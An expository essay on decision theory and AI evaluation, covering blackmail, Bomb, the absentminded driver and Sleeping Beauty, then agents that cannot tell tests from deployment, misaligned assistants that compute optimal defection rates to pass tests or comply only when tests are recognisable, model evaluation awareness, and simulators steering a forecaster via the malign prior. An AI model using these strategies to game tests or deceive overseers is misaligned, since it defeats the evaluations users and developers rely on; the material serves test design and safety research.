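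Schwarz thinks this is the wrong way to decide. His *On Functional Decision Theory* is based on a referee report he wrote for a philosophy journal, which rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his version, the agent faces ruin unless it pays a blackmailer $1, once, and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. He considers it insane not to pay. Agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this agent can no longer avoid blackmail because it is already facing it. He also finds it odd that FDT favours refusing almost entirely because of what happens in worlds where nobody threatens the agent, since the agent never refuses anything in those worlds.

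In October 2022, a reader correctly objected that FDT would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand was small enough. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and FDT would then still refuse. The objection showed that the example should have specified the blackmailer's error rate, but it didn't show that Schwarz was wrong about FDT.

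Schwarz would rather protect an agent from blackmail by changing what it wants. A CDT agent too proud to give in would refuse, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. The same reader complained that this confuses goals with strategies. It also has a practical drawback, because an agent that hates giving in will refuse even when the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, and so can't be deterred.

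### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to forecast her choice and put the bomb in Left only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She learns from a note that the bomb is there because the forecast was Right. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any future prediction.

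CDT and EDT agents take Right. FDT recommends Left. To put numbers on this, suppose that she would give $10 million to avoid such a death. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb, she burns only if the predictor errs, and her average loss is

10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $0.00000000000000001

If her policy is to take Right, she loses almost exactly $100. Right is the better policy only if avoiding the bomb is worth more than 100 trillion trillion dollars to her.

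Taking Left in Bomb breaks the principle that an agent should not knowingly take the worse option, which MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Paying the driver in the city or paying after a lost coin toss also breaks it, so a defender of UDT has already given it up. But burning to death to avoid a fee is harder to accept than losing $1,000 to someone who has saved your life.

Replying to MacAskill, Abram Demski accepts the recommendation and compares the agent to a gambler who lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The bet was still a good one. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everyone who goes through that process. But a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 to get out of her bet, and MacAskill asks why she shouldn't.

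MacAskill also doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that, judged by your prior, you should order avocado. Demski answers, convincingly, that a policy can depend on what you have learned, and "order whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "order avocado". Under UDT, you should ignore what you have learned only when a policy of ignoring it has higher expected value by your prior, as in Bomb.

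Another reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the forecast depends only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. Her best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, so UDT gives the common-sense answer. If the simulation saw a bomb, an agent who sees one may be the simulation. A purely selfish agent might reason that a simulation has nothing to lose, so she should choose as if she were real and take Right. UDT can't express that kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The reader thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, but saw no reason to build an AI with such values. The reader's argument doesn't address the case of an agent who knows that she is real and that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing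 a bomb.

### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely on the grounds that agents who follow it get more of what they want. *On Functional Decision Theory* questions this with a case called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 20, and never existing 0, and there is a 90% chance that his father's decision matched whatever FDT recommends. Under FDT, the expected value of staying childless is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and that of having children is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so a son who follows FDT has children, while a son of the same father who follows CDT stays childless and gets 100.

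Some of Schwarz's readers replied that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own father had, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced it. Another reader objected that staying childless gives a CDT agent a good life but leaves an FDT agent with no life at all, so the comparison is unfair because the payoffs change with the agent's theory. But a CDT son and an FDT son can have the same father and the same options, and differ only in how they evaluate them. The case is a serious problem for anyone who defends FDT from a designer's point of view. FDT's advice makes sense for someone designing the whole family, but someone designing only the son can't affect what the father did, and would build a son who stays childless.

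Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz replies that the result depends on how one measures success. CDT agents do better among those already facing blackmail, but FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because fewer people blackmail them.

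*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the comparison more exact by including how much an agent's decision theory affects the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get far more money on average if the prediction depends entirely on the theory, while two-boxers get $1,000 more if the theory has no effect on it. So agents' average winnings can't show which theory is better unless we specify how the predictor works.

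### What the predictor's reliability settles

In XOR blackmail, UDT refuses to pay regardless of the predictor's accuracy, because paying never prevents termites and adds $100 to the loss every time a letter arrives. EDT's answer depends on the accuracy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, refusing after getting the letter would mean an even chance of termites, and an EDT agent still pays. It refuses, as UDT does, only when the accuracy falls to about 62%.

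In the other cases, as in Newcomb's problem, it matters why the predictor is reliable. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. If the driver in the desert judged people by nationality alone, she could be right 99% of the time, but a policy of paying wouldn't improve a particular Scot's chance of a lift. Neal suggests that such cases may be less simple for FDT, because the people whose past choices revealed the pattern had decision procedures too, and an FDT agent might imagine them choosing differently along with itself. Demski similarly suggests that if 10% of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they all read as children, one such Scot who imagines one-boxing might have to imagine the rest of that 10% one-boxing too.

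MacAskill objects that FDT then needs a sharp line between a mere statistical pattern and a prediction, so a tiny physical change could reverse its advice. Demski replies that any theory that recommends maximizing expected utility will switch its advice at some point as the details change. This answers the complaint about sharpness, but FDT's defenders still have to say where the line is, and MacAskill doubts that they can. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before answers that ours shows as positive and omits it from those that ours shows as negative. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country, and he thinks there is no further fact to find. If he is right, making the predictor more accurate wouldn't settle where the line is.

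If the predictor were perfect, nobody whose policy is to take Left would ever see a bomb, so Bomb could not happen to them. One of Schwarz's readers dismissed the blackmail case for the same reason, and Schwarz answered that he had meant a predictor who can err. So the critics need an error rate above zero, and the defenders need it to be low enough that the policy still does better on average. With the figures used above for Bomb, the two sides disagree about every rate between zero and one in 100,000. Within that range, a better predictor means that fewer people with a policy of taking Left will find a bomb there, but anyone who does can still save herself by paying $100.

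## An AI that cannot tell a test from real use

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who, unlike the homeowner and the hitchhiker, doesn't know which situation he is in when he chooses. He is going home at night along a road with two junctions that look the same. Exiting at the first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. Exiting at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches a junction, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

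He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues, and neither policy ever takes him home. Suppose he instead continues with probability p at each junction. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. With this policy he ends up in the dangerous area on 1/3 of drives, at home on 2/9 and at the motel on 4/9.

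Randomising never helped the chatbot that received the same message from 1,000 people, because its total was linear in the share it answered. It can help the driver, because his average payoff depends on the product of the probabilities of his choices at the two junctions, but he has to randomise afresh at each one. If he tossed a coin before leaving and followed the result at both junctions, he would get 0 on some drives and 1 on the others, and never reach home.

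A UDT driver treats "at a junction" as his input and picks the p that maximises 4p − 3p², so he doesn't need to work out which junction he has reached.

### What to believe at a junction

An updating driver has to ask which junction he is at, and his answer can conflict with his own plan. Suppose he can't randomise, so he plans always to continue. Under this plan he passes both junctions on every drive, so when he reaches one he might give each a probability of 1/2. Exiting then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But a driver who acts on this reasoning will exit at the first junction and get 0.

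Reaching a junction tells the driver nothing new about the drive, because every drive reaches one. He therefore can't justify changing his plan by saying he has learned something since he made it, as an agent that refuses to pay after a lost coin toss can. If he wants to abandon a plan that was best when he set off, something is wrong with his beliefs or with how he uses them.

Philosophers debate such beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of wakings follow heads. "Halvers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once.

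*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines general versions of both positions. Generalised thirding weights each point by how often the agent expects to visit it. Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to complete courses of events, such as "exit at the second junction", and counts each only once, however many choices the agent makes in it.

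CDT works with thirding. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 visits the first junction once per drive and the second 2/3 of a time, so he believes he is at the first with probability 1 ÷ (5/3) = 3/5. His choice now has no effect on what he does at the other junction. If he is at the first and continues, he can therefore expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

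Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since the two options are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan. At any other p, one option is better, so only the best plan is stable.

EDT combined with double halving agrees with the driver's original plan. An EDT driver takes his choice now as evidence that he chooses the same way at the other junction, so he evaluates p for both junctions together. Every possible drive includes a junction, so double halving leaves the probabilities of the drives as they were at the start, and he again maximises 4p − 3p².

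The other two pairings do not lead to the best plan. If a CDT driver who uses double halving plans to continue with probability 2/3, he thinks he is at the first junction with probability 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue more often. An EDT driver who uses thirding maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). He counts a drive twice if it continues past the first junction but only once if it ends there, so he gives too little weight to the loss from exiting early.

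| | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Continues with probability 0.67, worth 1.33 | Continues with probability 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | Continues with probability 0.53, worth 1.28 | Continues with probability 0.67, worth 1.33 |

So the driver's case shows that one can't choose a decision theory and a view of self-locating belief separately, but it doesn't refute updating. A TDT driver also treats his two choices as one, so he needs double halving for the same reason as the EDT driver.

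Even the successful pairings only guarantee that an agent with the best plan will keep to it, and an agent with a bad plan may keep to that too. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the player faces one question that may come up twice, with answers L, C and R, and then another with answers X and Y. She gets 5 for answering L, then R, then X, and 1 for answering R the first time and then Y. Every other course is worth 0. A CDT player who plans on C and X sees no gain in changing her answer from C only once, because getting the 5 requires changing it both times. An EDT player with the same plan considers changing her answer both times and finds that tossing a coin between L and R is worth 1/4 × 5 = 1.25. But if she starts with R and Y, which is worth 1, she keeps that plan, because moving to the better one means changing her answers to both questions at once. An agent that compares whole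 policies, as in UDT1.1, finds the better plan.

### Forgetting by design

The driver's two junctions form one information set, because he can't tell them apart. An agent has perfect recall if it can always work out from its current information set which information sets it has already passed through and what it did at each. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. The driver has an extreme form called absentmindedness, in which the agent can pass through the same information set twice in one course of events.

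Game theorists long treated such problems as curiosities, because people don't forget according to rules that anyone could write down. AI systems can forget in this way, and Tewolde and colleagues list several reasons why they would. A company may run copies of one program that don't share what they learn. An AI that takes the wheel after a driver makes serious mistakes may have to judge the driver's skill without being allowed to store information about him. A developer may also run an agent in simulation before using it, and the agent will have no record of the simulation when it is used for real.

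*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this last kind in a set of benchmark problems. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out that testing an agent in simulation relies on the agent being unable to tell the simulation from the real world and forgetting whether it has been in a simulation before. Finding the best policy for such problems is computationally hard in general, but the simplest ones can be solved by hand.

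### One simulation, then the real money

Suppose a user wants an AI agent to manage his savings. The agent gets a utility of 1 for investing the money and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent in one simulation. If it steals there, he never gives it the money and it gets 0. The agent knows all this but can't tell the simulation from real use. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* to connect forgetting with copying.

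If the agent steals with probability p whenever it has to choose, it passes the simulation with probability 1 − p and then gets 1 or 3:

(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = 1 + p − 2p²

The slope is 1 − 4p, which is zero at p = 1/4, so the agent does best by stealing with probability 1/4. Its expected utility is then 1 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 9/8, compared with 1 for always investing and 0 for always stealing. Under this policy, the user catches the agent in simulation 4 times in 16. The agent passes and invests 9 times in 16, and passes and steals 3 times in 16.

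As in the driver's case, a CDT agent with thirder beliefs has no reason to deviate from this policy while following it. It expects 1 simulated run and 3/4 of a real one, so it believes it is in the simulation with probability 4/7. Stealing is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Investing is worth 4/7 × 1.5 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/7, because passing the simulation leads to a real run with an expected utility of 1.5. As in Neal's argument for taking one box, this requires the simulated agent to care about what happens outside the simulation.

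With a second simulation, this agent would never steal, because its expected utility would be (1 − p)² × (1 + 2p) = 1 − 3p² + 2p³, which is highest at p = 0. In general, if stealing is worth s and investing is worth 1, the agent always invests once there are at least s − 1 simulations. If stealing were worth 100, for example, 99 simulations would be needed.

Tewolde and colleagues also describe the agent as a team of two players with the same goal, one in the simulation and one in the real world. If the players knew their roles, the first would invest and the second would steal, for a utility of 3. If the user instead assigned the roles at random and in secret, the players could still agree beforehand that one would invest and the other steal. The investor would be in the simulation half the time, so the plan would be worth 1/2 × 3 = 3/2, still more than 9/8. The agent is limited to 9/8 only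 if both players must also follow the same rule, as two copies of one program with the same input do. The user therefore relies both on neither run being able to tell where it is and on the two runs being unable to follow different rules.

### Testing compared with forecasting

The user in this example observes what the agent does on one input and hopes it will do the same on another. The predictors in earlier problems instead forecast what the agent would do in the situation that matters. This difference affects how much an updateless agent can be trusted.

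Suppose the agent can tell the real run from the simulation. If the user relies on the simulation alone, a UDT agent compares whole policies and finds that investing in the simulation and stealing in reality is worth 3. CDT and EDT agents reach the same result one step at a time. So being updateless doesn't make an agent with bad goals safe to use after a test it can recognise. Suppose instead that the user can also read the agent's code and predict perfectly what it will do with the real money. This is the hitchhiker's problem again. A UDT agent invests even when it knows the money is real. CDT and EDT agents would steal the money, so the user never gives it to them.

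It also matters whether the user foresees the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that Bob has built. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it takes her $100,000 for Bob. She can pay $2,000 to simulate it first. If the simulation reveals what the robot will actually do, both can be better off than with no deal.

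If the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob can lower the robot's chance of cooperating to 5/6. Lending is then worth 5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0 to Alice, so she can't earn back the $2,000 cost of the simulation and has no reason to run it. Without a simulation, Bob would send a robot that always defects, so she doesn't lend. Unlike either version of Alice, the user with the savings sees one random choice by the agent. The agent makes a new random choice in the real run, so it can pass the simulation and then steal.

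### A thousand tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to a company with an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if they reveal no deliberately insecure code. If deployed, the assistant handles 10,000 real tasks. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that once deployed it would rather write insecure code ("defect") than secure code ("comply").

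A misaligned assistant that pursues its goals competently would defect at whatever rate serves those goals best, given how the company tests it. An evaluator might instead assume that it defects at a fixed rate, say on 1% of inputs. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests would then be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, and if it passed them all, the evaluator would put the odds that it is misaligned at less than 1 in 20,000.

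Suppose the tests look exactly like real tasks and the assistant has no memory of them. It must then use one defection rate, p, everywhere. Let each real task be worth 1 to it if it defects and u if it complies, with 0 for not being deployed. It maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000

The first factor is the AI's chance of passing every test. If complying is worth no more to the AI than not being deployed, then u = 0 and the expression is proportional to (1 − p)^1,000 × p. Raising p lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two effects balance when 1 − p = 1,000p, which gives p = 1/1,001.

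The assistant's chance of passing every test is (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or about 37%. If it passes, it defects on about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks. A clean record lowers the company's probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The same 1,000 results are therefore much weaker evidence than the fixed-rate calculation suggested. But the assistant that adapts to the tests does less damage on each deployment, because the fixed-rate assistant would have defected on 100 real tasks.

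*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) names two effects of the tests on a misaligned agent. The screening effect is that the agent sometimes misbehaves in a test and so reveals itself. The disciplining effect is that an agent that passes still behaves well on many real tasks, because it has to follow the same policy in tests and in real use. With u = 0, adding tests improves screening only a little. The assistant would pass ten tests 39% of the time, and no number of tests brings that below about 36.8%. More tests do keep improving discipline, and after 10,000 of them the assistant would defect on about one real task in 10,000.

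The balance depends heavily on u. If complying is worth more than 1/1,001 to the assistant, its best policy is never to defect, because it has too much to lose by failing a test. If complying is worth −1, deployment is worth nothing to it unless it defects often, so it defects on about half of all inputs and has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. Testing alone works least well on an agent that is nearly indifferent between complying and not being deployed.

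These results assume that the agent keeps to the policy that was best before the tests began. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and note that an agent can meet it using either CDT with thirding or EDT with a form of halving. An agent that used CDT with halving or EDT with thirding might defect more or less often than calculated, as the driver did. Evaluators would therefore want to know how an agent reasons about its own location as well as what it wants.

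### What the tester has to commit to

A company can sometimes gain by deploying an agent it knows is misaligned. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that loses 1 by doing a task properly and gains R by doing it badly. The agent will never choose to behave well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because it would then expect to lose from being deployed. With R = 9, the limit is 90%. If the company gains 1 from a good result and loses 1 from a bad one, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the company.

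If the company demands a perfect record over many tests, it will reject almost every misaligned agent. When half of all agents are aligned, the average value is then about 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The company does better with a pass mark just below 90%. A misaligned agent that behaves well slightly more often than the pass mark requires is almost sure to pass, and the average value rises to nearly 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

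The company can get the higher figure only if it commits to the pass mark in advance. Without that commitment, a company that expects to profit from a misaligned agent that has passed would also be willing to deploy one that hasn't, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that a company that can't commit can never average more than the 0.5 it would get by rejecting every misaligned agent. The company is in the same position as someone who made a good plan before a coin toss and wants to abandon it afterwards.

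Commitment matters even more if the agent remembers its tests. The company could keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99 with equal probability. Each of the first 100 tasks is then equally likely to be the real one. A misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting, and might have to do the real task properly in the meantime, so it misbehaves on the first task. The company catches it 99 times in 100. But one time in 100 the company must deploy an agent it has never tested, and it would then rather run a test. If the agent knows that the company will do so, the scheme stops working. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, tests are useless to the company if the agent has perfect recall, but can still screen an agent that forgets them.

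### If the agent can tell the difference

The reasoning so far depends on the agent being unable to tell tests from real tasks. A misaligned assistant that can always tell them apart, and cares only about real outcomes, complies in all 1,000 tests and defects on all 10,000 real tasks. The tests then can't show whether it is misaligned.

Partial information can do nearly as much harm. Suppose that no test is unmistakably a test, but a share Q of real tasks are unmistakably real. With u = 0, the assistant's payoff becomes proportional to (1 − p)^1,000 × [Q + (1 − Q)p], where p is now its defection rate on ambiguous inputs. Once Q exceeds 1/1,001, the payoff is highest at p = 0. A misaligned assistant then passes every test, just as an aligned one does, and Kovařík, Petersen and their co-authors stress that adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

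Chen and colleagues derive a condition that test designers can aim for, which is that everything the agent could observe in deployment also appears in tests with at least some fixed minimum probability. If this holds, the agent may receive any amount of information about where it is, and a company that can commit to its rule and runs enough tests will still reject almost every misaligned agent that would rather not be deployed than comply. Tests therefore don't have to be perfect copies of real use.

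The company must also be able to recognise bad behaviour. If an agent can do harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake, a clean record is no evidence against that kind of harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

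### Whether current models suspect tests

Taylor and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Others there have tried to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. None of the models could reliably tell transcripts of these tests from transcripts of real deployment. The assumption that an AI can't tell a test from real use therefore held reasonably well for those models and that kind of work.

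The assumption that an AI cannot tell a test from real use is less secure for newer models. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a September news report. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

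That figure is high, but suspicion alone doesn't make a test useless. The agent with the savings assigns a probability of 4/7 to being in a simulation, which is part of what restrains it. A test's usefulness depends on whether the model is more suspicious in tests than in real use. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of each and suspects a test in 96% of tests. If it also suspects one in 96% of real uses, its suspicion carries no information, and it should still assign a probability of 1/2 to being in a test. If it suspects one in only 10% of real uses, then a run that raises no suspicion is real with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or 96%. A misaligned model could use that difference, so evaluators need to know how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one.

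## A forecasting AI that may be inside someone else's simulation

Developers test an AI to learn how it behaves, but strangers might simulate one to change what the real AI tells its users. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent forecaster that always tries honestly to predict what will be observed. Humanity must either fight an alien civilisation or give up territory to it, and asks the forecaster how likely the President would be, ten years later, to approve of each decision.

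In the real world, approval is more likely after a war, because humanity would probably win and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the forecaster also considers that it might be in a simulation. Simulating only the forecaster and its observations takes little computing power, so some civilisation could run millions of these simulations for every real crisis. That civilisation could show each simulated forecaster a disapproving President if it favoured war and an approving one if it favoured concession. The forecaster judges that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than humanity's, and therefore that simulators probably want the aliens to win. It predicts approval for concession, and the real humans give up their territory.

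The forecaster hasn't lied to anyone. If its reasoning about the simulators is right, its forecast comes true for almost every copy of the forecaster that makes it.

### One real copy and 1,000 simulated ones

Suppose that the real President would approve of a war with probability 0.9 and of a concession with probability 0.2. In each of 1,000 simulations, the makers ensure disapproval after war and approval after concession. A forecaster that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 copies calculates

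Approval after war: (1 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0) ÷ 1,001 = 0.09%

Approval after concession: (1 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 1) ÷ 1,001 = 99.92%

Even one simulation would reverse the advice, since the forecasts would then be 45% and 60%.

The forecaster doesn't have to be confident that the simulations exist. Suppose it gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 that somebody runs 1,000 of them. If it reasons as thirders do about Sleeping Beauty, it weights each possibility by the number of copies of itself in it. It then expects one simulated copy for every real one, and again forecasts 45% and 60%. A halver would put the chance of being simulated at about 0.1% and still favour war.

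The users would not share the thirder's conclusion. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer who loses his land protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence a forecaster, so his world is probably real. The forecaster agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it has received only one sentence from him, which a simulation could also produce with little compute.

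The AI's designers could make it assume that its users exist wherever it does. Simulators would then have to simulate everyone on Earth, but they might still do so if it let them shape the future of another universe. Matolcsi therefore thinks the larger mistake was asking the AI for a probability at all. The users care about the effects of their decision, which are far larger in the real world than in a small simulation.

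Some of Matolcsi's readers doubted that a forecaster could guess what simulators want. If simulators are as likely to favour one side as the other, their influence cancels out. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values. That is a fair reply about handing over power, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could tell which side simulators would take in a territorial dispute.

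### The Solomonoff prior

Matolcsi presents his story as a simpler version of an older argument about the Solomonoff prior. This prior treats everything an agent has observed as the output of some computer program, and each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's weight. To make a forecast, the agent discards the programs that don't match its observations so far and checks what the others output next. No computer can do this exactly, but some theorists treat it as the ideal that real forecasters approximate.

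In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside its hypotheses could steer the forecasts of anyone who uses it. Xu (2020) gives a fuller account in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs describe universes in which civilisations evolve. One of these civilisations might reproduce a forecaster's observations up to an important decision, then continue them in a way that serves its own aims.

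Wei Dai's version of the argument, which Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes, compares two descriptions of what a forecaster sees:

laws of physics + starting conditions + location of the real forecaster

laws of physics + simulators' starting conditions + location of their simulation

The second description doesn't need to mention the simulators or their technology, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. The two descriptions can therefore be about the same length, in which case 1,000 simulations get about 1,000 times the weight of the real forecaster. The simulators could get a similar weight from a single simulation by running it in a place that is easy to describe. If its description is ten bits shorter, it gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the real forecaster. Matolcsi concludes that his argument and Christiano's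 differ only in how they weight copies. Christiano's also works in an infinite universe, where one can't simply count them.

Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives simulators substantial weight, we should too, and that this would not be an attack. He changed his mind because the prior doesn't account for the forecaster being a machine inside the world it forecasts. The prior doesn't favor observations made by a decision-maker on a planet over observations from inside a star, so specifying that they come from the decision-maker takes extra bits. Simulators would only bother to imitate decision-makers, so the hypothesis that they produce the observations needs fewer of those bits.

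He still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about universes they can never visit. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises the further difficulty that simulators would have to understand the prior well enough to exploit it while using less computing power than the forecaster does. One reply is that algorithms for the same task often differ enormously in efficiency.

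Matolcsi also expects none of this to matter in the near future. He agreed with a reader that training is unlikely to produce such a forecaster, because systems learn what earns them reward in training, and speculating about distant simulators would not earn any.

### One answer for every copy

A UDT forecaster chooses one answer for all 1,001 copies, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be simulated. It compares the answers by what each would change in every place that a copy gives it. Suppose that approval reflects a good outcome, worth V in the real world and v in each simulation:

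Favour war: 0.9 × V + 1,000 × 0

Favour concession: 0.2 × V + 1,000 × v

Favouring war is better if v is less than 0.07% of V. If a simulation contains only the forecaster and stops soon afterwards, nobody in it benefits from the President's approval, so v is zero and the number of simulations makes no difference.

This works because of what the forecaster values. Suppose instead that a UDT forecaster values only accuracy, counts every copy's accuracy equally, and is penalized by the square of its error. If all the copies' users concede, its best forecast of approval is the average over the copies, 99.92%, just as before. One of Matolcsi's readers proposed building a forecaster that values only the accuracy of the answers it gives its makers in the real world. It would forecast 20% for concession no matter how many simulations there were.

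A forecaster that ignores simulators may also face fewer of them. If it would give the real-world answer regardless, simulators gain nothing by running 1,000 copies of it, much as a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who won't pay. One of Wyeth's readers suggested this defence. Another objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can reason this way, and that those beliefs come from the prior that the simulators exploit.

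The objection is a serious one for a forecaster whose model outputs only predicted observations, because the forecaster cannot separate the simulators' contribution from the rest. Dai's agent considers whole worlds, so it can look for the real users in each one and consider how its answer would affect them. But it still needs a prior over those worlds, and a prior that gives too much weight to the wrong worlds would also mislead it.

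### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out how an agent's choices depend on how it values its copies. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the fact that one exists, not to the company.) Armstrong describes his theory as a version of UDT for such cases. It uses the ordinary probabilities of events such as coin tosses, but doesn't assign a probability to the agent being a particular copy.

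In a dollar version of his main example, somebody offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon costs $x and pays $1 if the coin fell tails. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and she can't tell these wakings apart, so she buys every time or never.

If she adds up what she gains at every waking, buying is worth

1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she buys at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. If she averages the gains over the wakings in each outcome, buying is worth

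1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

so she buys only below 1/2. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halver. But both calculations use only the coin's probability of 1/2, and they differ only in how she combines the gains.

An observer therefore can't infer Beauty's beliefs from the price she pays. If she values the gains at every waking, she pays up to 2/3 of a dollar whether she combines CDT with thirding or EDT with halving, the two pairings that suited the driver. If she combines EDT with thirding, she pays up to 4/5 of a dollar, and at a price of 75 cents she loses 12.5 cents on average.

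Selfishness turns out to be harder to define than altruism. Suppose that the experimenters create one person after heads and two identical people after tails, and that each cares only about herself. If she attaches no value to a heads outcome in which the one person created is somebody else, buying is worth

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

and she pays up to 2/3. If she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, she pays up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable idea.

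The same approach makes the "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment less strange. Physicists can't tell whether the universe is small or enormous, and the philosopher offers to bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one that it is enormous, because it would then contain a trillion trillion times as many copies of him. Armstrong finds these odds reasonable for a philosopher who adds up everyone's gains, since all those copies would win the bet too, but a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds. The forecaster that counts accuracy equally in all 1,001 copies is like the philosopher who adds up everyone's gains. Whether its users want this depends on whether they value accuracy in a simulation.

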